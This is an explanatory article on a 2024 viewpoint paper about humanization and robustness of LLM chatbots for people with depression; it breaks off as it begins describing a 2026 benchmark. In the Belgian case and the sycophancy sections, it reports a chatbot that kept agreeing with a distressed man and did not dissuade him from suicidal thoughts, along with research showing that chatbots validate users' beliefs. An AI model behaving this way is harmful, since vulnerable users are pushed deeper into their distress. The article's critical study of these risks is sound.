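# Andrea Ferrario on humanization and robustness of LLM chatbots for people with depression

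## The 2024 paper, its authors and the chatbots it discusses

A chatbot is a program that converses with a user in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produce language by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2024) discuss two obstacles to using such chatbots responsibly to support people with depression. The first is humanization, meaning what designers do to make a chatbot simulate human traits such as empathy or humour. The second is a lack of robustness. A robust model keeps performing well when its input changes in ways that should not matter, but researchers usually test for this without considering how people with depression use language.

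The article appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *JMIR Mental Health* on 2 July 2024. According to the journal's record, Ferrario and colleagues submitted it on 19 January, open peer review ran from 22 January to 18 March, and the journal accepted it on 27 April. It is a viewpoint paper, so it argues for a position. It had no participants and contains no new data, unless one counts a figure with a few sentences that ChatGPT-4 produced in December 2023 in the voice of patients with mild and severe depression. Readers can therefore judge it only by its reasoning and its sources, a few of which support less than the paper suggests.

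### How an LLM chatbot works

An LLM handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, based on everything written so far. The program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. After the words "Today I felt more useless than", for example, "usual" would get a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting its billions of parameters so that the piece that actually came next becomes more probable. To make it a chatbot, they train it further on dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers. They usually also place instructions before the conversation that give the model a name, a manner and a role, so one company can use the same model as a tutor and another as a warm, patient listener.

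Ferrario and colleagues liken the process to a search engine's autocomplete, which is a reasonable rough description of the mechanism. They also hold that an LLM does not understand what its user writes, but this is a disputed philosophical claim.

Older chatbots follow rules. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in the user's sentence and used a template to turn the sentence into a reply, so that "I am unhappy" might come back as "How long have you been unhappy?" It played a Rogerian psychotherapist, a role that needs very little knowledge of the world because the therapist mostly reflects a client's statements back. Later rule-based chatbots follow preprogrammed scripts and decision trees, as *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (2026) explains. A clinician could in principle read every line in such a program before any patient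 sees one. Nobody can do that with an LLM chatbot, because it composes its replies during the conversation. It can therefore follow the user to any topic and take on almost any persona, but a small change in the user's wording can also change its answer.

### Why the authors chose depression

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Depression*, describes depression as a low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest, that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. People may sleep badly, lose or gain appetite, and find it hard to concentrate. They may also feel worthless, hopeless about the future and think about dying, so a careless reply from a chatbot could do more damage than it would in most conversations people have with software.

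The authors give several reasons for choosing depression as their case. It is expensive and affects over 300 million people (WHO puts the number at 332 million for 2021), and WHO ranks it as the largest single contributor to disability worldwide. Psychiatrists are scarce and suffer from burnout. Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, cite estimates of about four psychiatrists per 100,000 people worldwide, and about one in most low- and middle-income countries. Researchers have also already run trials of older chatbots.

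The 2024 paper gives the economic impact of depression as 1.6% of US gross domestic product, though nothing in the paper depends on the exact percentage. It cites Chodavadia, Teo and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and economic burden of depression and anxiety symptoms among Singaporean adults*, a survey that mentions the US figure in a single sentence of its introduction, as an estimate from earlier studies of diagnosed depression. The survey itself found that symptoms of depression and anxiety together cost Singapore 2.9% of its GDP, mostly because people with symptoms get less done at work.

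Prevalence, cost and burnout are evidence that people need more help than they get, but not that chatbots provide it. To support that second claim, the paper refers to "an ample body of scientific evidence" and cites a 2023 meta-analysis, *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, in which He, Yang and colleagues pooled 32 randomized trials with 6,089 participants. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference in improvement between the treated group and the comparison group, divided by the spread of the scores. For depressive symptoms, *g* was 0.29 at the end of treatment and 0.16 at later follow-up. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.29 means that the average person in the treated group did better than about 61% of the comparison group, and a *g* of 0.16 means better than about 56%.

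The trials therefore show a small effect. It does not seem to be an artefact of poor studies, since the trials with a low risk of bias gave a slightly larger figure (0.32), though there were only eight of those and 13 had a high risk. A bigger problem is that only 16 of the 32 trials tested chatbots in the ordinary sense. The rest tested animated characters, agents in virtual reality, or avatars of the kind therapists use with patients who hear voices. Eight trials recruited patients from psychiatric hospitals, and nine aimed directly at depression. In 14, the comparison group got only a place on a waiting list or an assessment. The search for studies ended in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

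The meta-analysis is decent evidence that some automated programs help a little with depressive symptoms, but it is hardly evidence about LLM chatbots, which need their own trials. Such trials have begun to appear. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, describes a recent randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot as the first of its kind.

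### Comfort, companionship and treatment

"Using a chatbot for depression" covers situations that have little in common. One person may turn to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for comfort. Its maker offers it for writing, coding and many other uses. Nobody designed that conversation as treatment, and probably no clinician knows about it. Another person may use a companion app, where the relationship is the product. Character.AI, launched in 2022, hosts millions of user-created characters, which would have no appeal if they did not seem like someone.

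Other chatbots are built specifically for therapy. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) describe one, Wysa, in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. The app, available since 2017, offers access to human support and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. A 2025 review, *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, reports a trial of Woebot, a similar program, in which users' depressive symptoms fell more over two weeks than those of a group that read a self-help e-book, with a moderate effect size of 0.44.

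Marketing blurs these lines. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) points out that companies have grown careful not to call their products therapists, but they still invite the comparison. Woebot's website called the program "your personal mental health ally" while promising "therapeutic solutions" without appointments or waiting rooms. Karim, an Arabic-language chatbot that a Silicon Valley start-up launched in 2016 for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, is harder to classify. Pozzi and De Proost report that the company presented Karim as a "friend", although it had adapted the program from a therapeutic chatbot and people used it for mental health support without supervision by a trained professional. Karim therefore functioned as something close to treatment, despite being labelled a companion.

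Ferrario and colleagues do not separate the use of purpose-built therapeutic tools from the use of general-purpose chatbots. Their topic is "therapeutic support", and their evidence of benefit comes from purpose-built tools, but the LLM tests they cite used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This affects how widely their conclusions apply, because the designer of a therapeutic tool can decide how human it should seem, test it with patients, and begin each session by explaining its limits. Someone who turns to a general-purpose chatbot has no such session, and its designers did not have that person in mind.

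### The authors and two earlier papers

According to the University of Zurich, Andrea Ferrario has a master's degree in physics from Milan and a doctorate in mathematics from ETH Zurich, worked for five years as a data consultant for financial services, and then directed an analytics laboratory at ETH from 2018 to 2023. He joined the university's institute of biomedical ethics in 2024 to work on philosophical and ethical problems of AI in health care, and now leads the research line "Epistemology and Ethics of AI" at IDSIA, a Swiss institute for AI research. Ferrario has also written on trust in AI, and the 2024 paper cites one of these works, *How much do you trust me?* (2023), in a warning that users may overtrust chatbots.

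Jana Sedlakova is a philosopher and ethicist, and the 2024 paper is the third article of her Zurich doctoral thesis, *Ethical and Epistemic Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*. She now works at the Ethox Centre, a bioethics institute at the University of Oxford. In 2025 she proposed in DIZH's *DSI Insights* that people should think of a therapy chatbot as a fictional character rather than a digital therapist. Manuel Trachsel, the clinician of the three, trained in medicine, psychology and philosophy, according to the University of Basel's *CV of Manuel Trachsel*. He heads clinical ethics at four Basel hospitals, including the psychiatric clinics, and is lead editor of the *Oxford Handbook of Psychotherapy Ethics*.

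Much of the paper's philosophy comes from two earlier papers. In the first, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022) ask whether a therapy chatbot is a tool or an agent, and find that neither word fits well. A chatbot does more than a worksheet or a relaxation recording, because it delivers its techniques in conversation and users respond to it as they would to a partner. But it is not an equal partner, as a human therapist is. A chatbot can also supply facts about relationships, the mind or psychological processes, which they call third-person knowledge. They argue that this knowledge is not enough to give patients the new understanding of themselves that therapeutic change depends on. They conclude that chatbots should keep to specific, limited functions.

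Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Therapeutic conversational artificial intelligence and the acquisition of self-understanding*, agree that present chatbots are not digital therapists but think self-understanding is a more complicated matter. There is good reason to agree with them, since people sometimes see themselves more clearly after writing in a diary, which understands nothing. Even if a chatbot lacks insight into a patient, the patient may still gain insight by talking to it. A narrower objection remains, which is that a therapist may notice and object if the patient draws a wrong and harmful conclusion, and it is far from clear that a chatbot will.

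In the other paper, *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that accurate predictions don't make an AI system an expert. They are responding to scholars who hold that when an AI system predicts better than people do, we should grant it expertise and authority, and that people then have an obligation to rely on it. The paper draws on virtue epistemology, a branch of philosophy that explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities and character of the knower. On this account, an expert has to understand the field and show certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice, the conclusion covers LLMs, and AI can hold at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

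The authors argue that when someone successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. An example might be a psychiatrist who knows when to trust a screening program's score. How much that psychiatrist would need to know about an LLM is an awkward question, because the 2024 viewpoint paper expresses doubt that psychiatrists will understand these systems in depth.

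Not everyone accepts that authority requires understanding. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some systems are epistemic authorities because they are demonstrably reliable and superior to the user, and that their outputs should then replace the user's own reasoning rather than merely add to it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that comparing AI with experts need not mean that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. This seems right, and it weakens the inference that people should not defer to AI because it is not an expert. But the dispute matters less than one might expect for a chatbot that talks with people who have depression. Even Lange's argument requires demonstrated reliability, and a trial that finds an average drop in symptoms does not show that the chatbot's advice to a particular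 person is reliable.

The viewpoint paper applies this to the clinic, where a chatbot that passes for a specialist in, for example, adolescent depression can lead patients to treat it as a therapist when it is at best a support system. Ferrario and coauthors argue that LLM chatbots could support many people with depression, but that designers give them simulated traits such as empathy, which may lead vulnerable users to expect care and understanding that the chatbots cannot give. Human therapists who fail a patient answer to professional standards, but no equivalent standards apply to chatbots. The underlying models also react too strongly to trivial changes in wording, and developers do not check whether the models recognise how people with depression speak and write, or how that changes over the course of the illness. Until designers and researchers have dealt with both problems, chatbots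 should assist mental health professionals, not replace them.

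## Human-like design and its risks for people with depression

Humanization is something designers do. Anthropomorphism is what users do when they attribute human traits to a chatbot. Ferrario and colleagues keep the two apart, and either can happen without the other. A designer can add jokes that leave everyone cold, and people scold printers that nobody designed to resemble a person. (As printed, the paper states that a chatbot "does need to be intentionally designed to mimic humans" before people anthropomorphize it. A "not" has probably dropped out, since the sentence cites well-known work on people's social responses to ordinary computers.)

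### Cues and their benefits

Researchers call the features that make a chatbot seem human "cues". Verbal cues include informal language and phrases such as "I understand". Emojis are nonverbal cues, and an avatar is a visual cue. A relational cue is a persona, such as a friend or a therapist, and it tends to determine the other cues. For example, a designer who wants the chatbot to act like a friend will probably give it a first name, a smiling face and a casual tone.

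Designers no longer control all of a chatbot's human-like features when it uses an LLM. The model has learned from text people wrote, so it produces phrases like "I think" and "I feel" without special instructions. Users can also ask it to adopt a persona they choose. Ferrario and colleagues follow the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his coauthors in describing LLMs as role-players that can take on a very wide range of characters.

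Ferrario and coauthors concede that human-like cues have benefits, citing studies that link them to a better user experience, more trust, more engagement and a sense of relationship with the chatbot. In mental health care, engaged users might be less likely to drop out. A good relationship with the chatbot might also make treatment work better, as the therapeutic alliance (the bond between patient and therapist, and their agreement on goals and tasks) does in ordinary therapy. But the two works cited for this are about psychotherapy between people, and the authors assume that a bond with a program has the same effect.

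Human-like cues seem to have a small positive effect, on average, on users' social responses, which include attitudes, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour. This finding comes from Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments with text-based chatbots of all kinds, as reported in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026). The effect varied with the type of cue (verbal or other), the task and how structured the conversation was. Klein's analysis partly addresses a criticism in the 2024 paper that no one had systematically studied which cues lead to which outcomes.

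However, people can feel rapport with a chatbot without recovering from depression. Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of how well health chatbots communicate and found few that had measured effects on health. It is also hard to count trust as a benefit without knowing whether the chatbot deserves it. The 2024 paper lists trust among the advantages of human-like design and overtrust among its dangers, and researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring only how much people trust a chatbot.

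### The argument about empathy

The authors' main example is empathy, because it is a key component of psychotherapy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be empathetic is to achieve a genuine understanding of what another person is experiencing or trying to express.
2. Understanding involves grasping meanings and causal relationships, testing alternatives and giving good reasons. People develop it within a community that has standards for doing these things well.
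3. An LLM computes which words are likely to come next, and the meaning of the user's message plays no part in the computation.
4. An LLM therefore does not understand its user, and its "empathy" is a different thing under the same name.

They draw the same conclusion about words like "compassionate", "polite" and "authoritative", and want people to describe chatbots in more fitting terms where possible.

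The third step is the weakest. "Computing likely next words" describes the model's output, but not what has to happen inside the network to produce it. Some representation of the facts that funerals follow deaths and that people grieve helps a model continue a conversation sensibly after "my brother's funeral was on Friday". Philosophers disagree about whether such representations could ever amount to understanding, and a description of the output can't settle that.

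The first step is also narrower than it looks, because *Tool or Companion?* distinguishes cognitive empathy (understanding another person's emotion) from affective empathy (sharing it) and from the concern that moves people to help. A chatbot might understand a user well and still feel nothing and want nothing for that person. In Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that chatbots "don't care about anything" and will tell people whatever they prefer to hear. Her objection seems a better basis for the authors' conclusion, because it does not require a theory of understanding.

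Even people who like the idea of empathetic chatbots accept much of that conclusion. *In praise of empathic AI* describes ChatGPT as very good at *simulating* empathy. It cites a study in which health care professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an internet forum with those of verified physicians, and preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner. But the professionals were third parties, and the article recommends, as a next step, asking the people who receive the answers.

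The unresolved disagreement is about whether simulated empathy helps or harms. The conceptual argument that chatbots don't understand their users doesn't settle this, because a self-help book doesn't understand its reader either, and few people would call it dangerous for that reason.

### From false expectations to harm

Ferrario and his coauthors briefly describe how a chatbot's human-like design could harm a person with depression. The chatbot seems empathetic, so the person believes that it cares and comes to expect warmth and acceptance. Because the model does not understand the person's situation, it eventually gives a reply that doesn't fit, which reinforces the person's negative beliefs or deepens their isolation.

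Suppose someone writes that they spent the whole day in bed and let everyone down, and gets five tips for better sleep in reply. The tips might feel like a rejection if they came from a chatbot that had opened every conversation for a month with "I'm here for you", whereas from a search engine they would only be useless.

This is plausible, since people with depression often interpret ambiguous events against themselves. But the only source cited in the passage is a preprint that Ferrario wrote with two other colleagues, about users who assign chatbots social roles that chatbots can't fill. Ferrario and his coauthors cite no study that followed people with depression to see whether a chatbot's warm persona led to disappointment and then to worse symptoms.

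Other research gives mixed support to the first part of this account, that users come to believe the chatbot cares. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized studies with 492 people. Participants followed a procedure designed to create closeness quickly and received replies that either a person or an LLM had written in advance. In emotional exchanges, the LLM's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled them as human, whereas people who open a chatbot app usually know they are talking to a chatbot.

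*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, similarly finds that people's experience of interacting with artificial agents can resemble their experience with humans, but that they attribute fewer basic social qualities to the agents and show them less moral concern. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* also reports that lonelier users are less inclined to trust AI, which complicates the expectation that the most vulnerable people will trust it too much. People with depression may respond differently from people in general, or from people who are lonely.

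### The Belgian case

The most serious evidence in the 2024 paper by Ferrario and colleagues is the case of a Belgian man with depression who, they write, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT-3.5. But the Brussels Times article they cite reports that the man, who was in his thirties and had two young children, had six weeks of intensive exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza. This chatbot used EleutherAI's open-source model GPT-J and was not Weizenbaum's 1966 program of the same name.

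An earlier version of the article attributed the technology to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The newspaper corrected this on 29 March 2023, almost ten months before the authors submitted their paper. The article describes the man as very anxious about the environment and doesn't mention depression.

The man's widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without his conversations with the chatbot. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that his psychiatrist agreed, although his widow had already been worried about his mental state before the intense conversations began. *La Libre*, which saw the exchanges, reported that the chatbot almost always followed the man's reasoning and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him. One case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot,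 but the opinion of two people who knew him well deserves some weight.

The mistake matters because it hides the part of the case most relevant to the paper. ChatGPT-3.5 was a general-purpose assistant, whereas Eliza came from Chai, a start-up that had further trained its model on human feedback. A company representative told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that EleutherAI was not to blame, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Such optimisation is humanization in the paper's sense, so the corrected facts support the authors' worry better than the published version does.

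The corrected facts fit less well with their causal explanation, in which a person expects warmth and gets a reply that misses the point. The man in Belgium seems to have received plenty of warmth, and the problem was that the chatbot kept agreeing with him.

### When a chatbot agrees too much

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that fits this pattern better. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This makes chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they tend to validate whatever the user believes. When a fluent, friendly companion confirms a user's worry, the user may hold it more firmly and express it more strongly in the next message. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, so it also moves further in that direction. The title refers to a psychiatric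 phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on both sides. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, who discussed a worrying event at work over ten turns. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation shows that such a loop can occur but gives much less evidence about how often one would start.

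Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and describe the direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's influence as limited. The most intensive users of ChatGPT are more likely to see it as a friend and also have worse psychological and social outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people use it more. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious predicted these shifts less well. If the same holds in mental health, a chatbot presented as an expert may be riskier than one presented as a friend.

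Their best evidence against human-like design comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give incorrect information and validate users' mistaken beliefs. Training for a human trait made the content of the replies worse, whatever users believed about the chatbot's inner life. The 2024 paper would have been stronger if it had described a mechanism like this.

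It is unclear how much of this carries over to depression. A chatbot that tends to give pleasing answers might immediately contradict a user who says "I am worthless", but it may be more likely to agree with a conclusion that sounds considerate, such as that the user's friends are better off if the user doesn't call them.

### The normativity gap and the role of designers

Ferrario and colleagues point out that a therapist's empathy and understanding belong to a professional setting with its own values and norms. Therapists must also be truthful and justify their beliefs, and they can be disciplined for ignoring their code of conduct. A chatbot can display empathy and understanding without having any of these obligations. Ferrario and colleagues use the term "normativity gap" for the distance between what a chatbot appears to be and the standards it can't meet.

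They think this makes failures hard to deal with. An inaccurate prediction is a technical error that engineers can define, measure and trace. But to assess a complaint that a chatbot lacked empathy, someone would have to establish whether it was not empathetic enough, by which objective measure, and whether the failure lasted long enough to justify a sanction.

The contrast is slightly overstated. Dohnány and colleagues stress that nobody can fully see what a large model has learned, so even technical faults in an LLM can be hard to trace. Researchers also measure empathy. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Elliott and coauthors on therapist empathy and client outcome, which required some way of scoring empathy. Professional bodies generally discipline therapists for particular acts, such as breaching confidentiality, without first measuring their empathy. Ferrario and colleagues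 accept that the line is unclear between people too.

Regulators could similarly require chatbots to give certain responses in certain situations. After the Belgian man's death, Chai started directing users who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. Checking whether an app does this requires no theory of empathy.

The remaining gap is that nobody can discipline a chatbot, so some person or company has to answer for what it does. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when use of their chatbots leads to harm, because they keep some control over the chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. This holds even though they can't control every output.

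Ferrario and colleagues argue that humanization is a challenge for the people who design and promote chatbots before it becomes a risk for users, and they present this as a departure from earlier research. A designer who wants to build an "empathetic" chatbot has to decide what that word could mean for a program that predicts text, and which role the program can fill. If the designer is confused about this, users will be too, and a disclaimer can only try to correct the confusion afterwards.

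This seems right, but there is a limit to what designers can remove. Dohnány and colleagues note that people may see a chatbot as human-like simply because it is fluent and adapts to them. A company can easily remove the avatar and emojis, but it can't easily remove the fluency, because that is why people use the product.

### The chatbot as a fictional character

If people respond to chatbots socially regardless, it may help to change what they think they are responding to. Some philosophers compare conversations with chatbots to games of make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless but have meaning within the fiction, much like a line in a play. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, add that users imagine the artificial agent as having a life of its own, and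 that the feelings involved are real. The agent can help calm an emotional state, but it can also prolong or intensify one.

Sedlakova, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has moved towards this view. In *Human-Like Epistemic Trust?*, Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues (2025) examine a "dichotomic" account, which separates an AI system's real abilities from its simulated ones, and a relational account. They propose the fictional character as a way to combine the strengths of both.

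The 2024 argument about empathy is largely dichotomic, so this is a friendly revision of it. In an October 2025 column, which DIZH summarises, Sedlakova keeps the earlier practical message that chatbots should complement professional therapy and that people should be open about the empathy being simulated.

Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, agree that comparing chatbots to fiction offers insight but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. It might not resolve them because a chatbot, unlike a novel, can address users by name and answer questions about their marriages, and users who follow a fictional character's advice still act in the real world. Treating a chatbot as fiction also protects users only while they keep the fiction in mind, which may be hardest when they are most distressed.

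### Which human-like features matter

The 2024 paper leaves open whether there is an "ethically acceptable, safe, and beneficial degree of humanization". Ferrario and three new coauthors returned to the question in a 2026 scoping review, which maps a field without grading its studies. They searched eight databases and repositories for ethical work on human-like LLM chatbots, found 910 records, 291 of them duplicates, and reviewed 22. Of these, 17 were published in 2025, only six were empirical, and 12 gave no explicit theory of why people anthropomorphize chatbots.

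The review finds no general verdict for or against human-like design in this literature. Whether a design is acceptable depends on the context, whether users know what they are dealing with, and what the design encourages them to believe. Simple features may be tolerable when they only make a chatbot easier to use. Human-like design becomes problematic when a chatbot simulates complex capacities, above all empathy and expertise, or takes on a role with strong moral expectations, such as friend, partner or therapist. People expect a friend to be loyal, for example, which a chatbot can't really be.

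This improves on the 2024 position because it gives designers a more usable question. They can ask which kinds of human-like features need a justification, rather than how human-like a chatbot can be before it is too human-like. A greeting or a typing indicator would usually be acceptable, but "I know exactly how you feel" would need a justification, and a stronger one in an app for people with depression than in an app for booking train tickets.

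The distinction between simple and complex features comes mostly from ethicists' arguments, including a paper by Ferrario himself, and six empirical studies are a weak basis for ranking the risks. The categories also overlap in practice. A first name and a few emojis are simple features, but after some months of daily conversation they may be enough for a user to see the chatbot as a friend. According to the review, many papers treat only one kind of attribution, and the literature neglects how the kinds combine.

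In therapy, the features the review considers most suspect, warmth and apparent understanding, are also the ones that would have to produce any benefit from a bond with the chatbot. Researchers would need to compare versions with and without these features over months, measuring symptoms, to find out whether a plainer chatbot would help people with depression as much. The review calls for such long-term research and notes that tests of ways to reduce human-like cues are still missing.

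## Robustness to wording and sensitivity to a patient's language

A plainer chatbot would still have to interpret what its users write. The 2024 paper's other main argument is that developers do not test this ability in a way that suits people with depression.

Researchers have no single definition of robustness, so Ferrario and colleagues describe what a robust model should do. Its output should not change disproportionately after a perturbation of the input, such as a typing error or a synonym. The model should stay accurate as the data change over time, for example when people start using new idioms. Small changes to the model itself, such as storing its parameters less precisely, should also make little difference.

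Developers often give the model a few worked examples along with its instructions. If the model's answers depend heavily on the order of these examples, a clinic that rearranges them could get different answers about patients whose words have not changed.

### Contextualized robustness

Ferrario and colleagues think ordinary robustness is necessary but not enough for a chatbot that supports people with depression. They propose a stricter requirement, contextualized robustness. The model should ignore variations in wording that don't matter, but it should also recognise its users' language patterns, including cultural ones, and respond appropriately as these patterns change over the course of the illness.

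Their example is a prompt that asks a model to label a patient's sentence, "Today, I felt more useless than usual and nobody knows it," as "normal" or "alerting". They don't give the correct label, but "alerting" seems reasonable, since the patient feels worse and is hiding it. The label should stay the same if the patient types "usless" or writes "no one" instead of "nobody". But it should probably change if "less" replaces "more", because the patient is then reporting an improvement, even though the edit is hardly bigger than the typing error.

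Synonyms are harder to judge. Feeling worthless is a recognised symptom of depression, so a clinician might hear a difference between "worthless" and "useless", even though the words look interchangeable. The patient also compares today with "usual", and a model given only this sentence has no information about what is usual for this patient.

Two simple measures make the demand more concrete. They are an explanatory gloss and don't come from the paper:

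- **Stability:** the share of rephrased messages whose label stays the same.
- **Responsiveness:** the share of real changes in a patient's state that change the label.

In an invented example, researchers collect 200 harmless rephrasings, and 50 pairs of messages from before and after a change that a clinician would consider large enough for a new label. A model that always answers "alerting" keeps its label in all 200 rephrasings (100% stability) and changes it in none of the 50 pairs (0% responsiveness). It would pass any test that only rephrases messages, but a therapist would learn nothing from it. A model with 90% stability and 80% responsiveness would be far more helpful.

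A model could score 100% on both measures while labelling every normal message "alerting" and every alerting message "normal", so researchers also have to compare its labels with clinicians' judgements.

Ferrario and colleagues define a robust LLM as one with an appropriate level of sensitivity, which leaves room for both stability under rewording and responsiveness to a patient's language. One could classify responsiveness as accuracy for a particular group of users instead of robustness, but that is mostly a dispute about names. A more serious problem is that the two requirements can conflict. Changing "I felt useless" to "Felt useless" seems harmless, but it removes a first-person pronoun, and the use of such pronouns is one of the patterns the model is supposed to detect. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in wording matter before testing begins, and the paper offers no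 rule for this.

### How depression affects language

Some of the patterns that Ferrario and colleagues cite come from speech. On average, people with depression pause more often and for longer than healthy people, and they speak more slowly, in a lower and more monotonous voice. Transcripts of their speech contain more first-person pronouns and modifying adverbs, and differ in the use of the past tense and of words about death, causation and achievement. People with depression tend to use simpler sentences, focus on themselves and ruminate, returning repeatedly to the same negative thoughts. On social media, instability in a person's use of words for negative emotions predicts depression.

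A chatbot that receives only typed text can't detect pauses, pitch or speed, so it couldn't use several of these patterns. The rest are group averages, and a pattern that separates two groups in a study may be of very little use in assessing one user. Many people without depression often write "I", for example when they describe a holiday. Comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones would probably work better, but this requires a record of those messages and some knowledge of how the person was doing when they wrote them.

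Some of the paper's sources also fit its purpose only loosely. The study it cites for pauses concerns depressive symptoms in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, and one of its main sources on word use is about depression in later life. The same patterns may not appear in a depressed student's messages.

The paper's sample sentences from ChatGPT-4 show what that model associates with mild and severe depression, but they aren't evidence of how patients talk. A developer who tested a chatbot on such sentences would mainly learn whether it shares ChatGPT-4's stereotype of how depressed people talk.

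Recognising a pattern also doesn't determine how the chatbot should respond. If a user ruminates on a failure, a chatbot that adapts to their language could keep returning to it too. The authors want models to react "appropriately" to changes in a patient's language, but don't define what that means in a conversation.

### The shortage of data from therapy

According to Ferrario and colleagues, contextualized robustness requires fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on carefully selected data. They knew of no public dataset of people with depression talking with therapists, with therapeutic chatbots or with others in everyday life. Most of the available text came from Twitter and Reddit. People write differently for strangers than for a therapist, and their posts don't record how a patient responds to a therapist's questions. Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose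 collecting data from patients in controlled settings. Even with suitable data, though, outsiders can't easily improve a proprietary model.

Confidentiality makes this shortage hard to fix, and it limits testing as well as training. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) used recorded research interviews with 189 adults, not therapy sessions. An animated interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, asked the questions. Researchers can obtain the interviews under an agreement, but the licence required Lin to process the transcripts locally, so the study could include only open models with up to 21 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones.

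### The evidence in the 2024 paper

Ferrario and colleagues base their claim that LLMs lack robustness mostly on PromptBench, a 2023 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. Its tests included typing errors, synonyms, translation into another language and back, and changes in the order of examples. Models such as T5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 often gave substantially different answers after changes that preserved the meaning. This is good evidence that the LLMs of 2023 were sensitive to wording in general. However, PromptBench did not test the language of people with depression, and developers have long since replaced these models.

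The paper's evidence about depression is weaker. It cites a small test by Farhat, *ChatGPT as a Complementary Mental Health Resource* (2023), to show that ChatGPT-3.5 was not robust enough for conversations with people who have symptoms of anxiety or depression, because it suggested medication. Farhat gave ChatGPT five queries, which covered help with anxiety, medication for anxiety, alternatives to medication, ChatGPT's own earlier answers, and medication for depression. ChatGPT listed drugs only on request, and it kept urging the user to consult a professional.

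A robustness test compares answers to inputs that differ in ways that shouldn't matter. A request for help with anxiety and a request for the names of drugs call for different answers, so answering them differently doesn't show poor robustness. Whether a chatbot should name drugs to someone who may be depressed is a question of safety policy, since a perfectly robust model could list them every time. Farhat also remarks that changing or repeating a prompt can alter the response, which does concern robustness, but doesn't report how often this happened.

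The same confusion appears when Ferrario and colleagues attribute harms such as misdiagnosis and missed signs of a crisis to a lack of robustness, since a model can make these mistakes with complete consistency. They also cite cases in which people deliberately bypassed a chatbot's safeguards, but this is a security problem and shows little about how the chatbot handles patients' ordinary language.

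### Newer tests of general robustness

Xiong, Wang and colleagues have since tested robustness with mental health material in *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (2026). They tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six models specialised for medicine or mental health. They added errors to the characters, words and sentences of the input at three levels of intensity. The models then classified disorders or wrote supportive replies, which GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 5.

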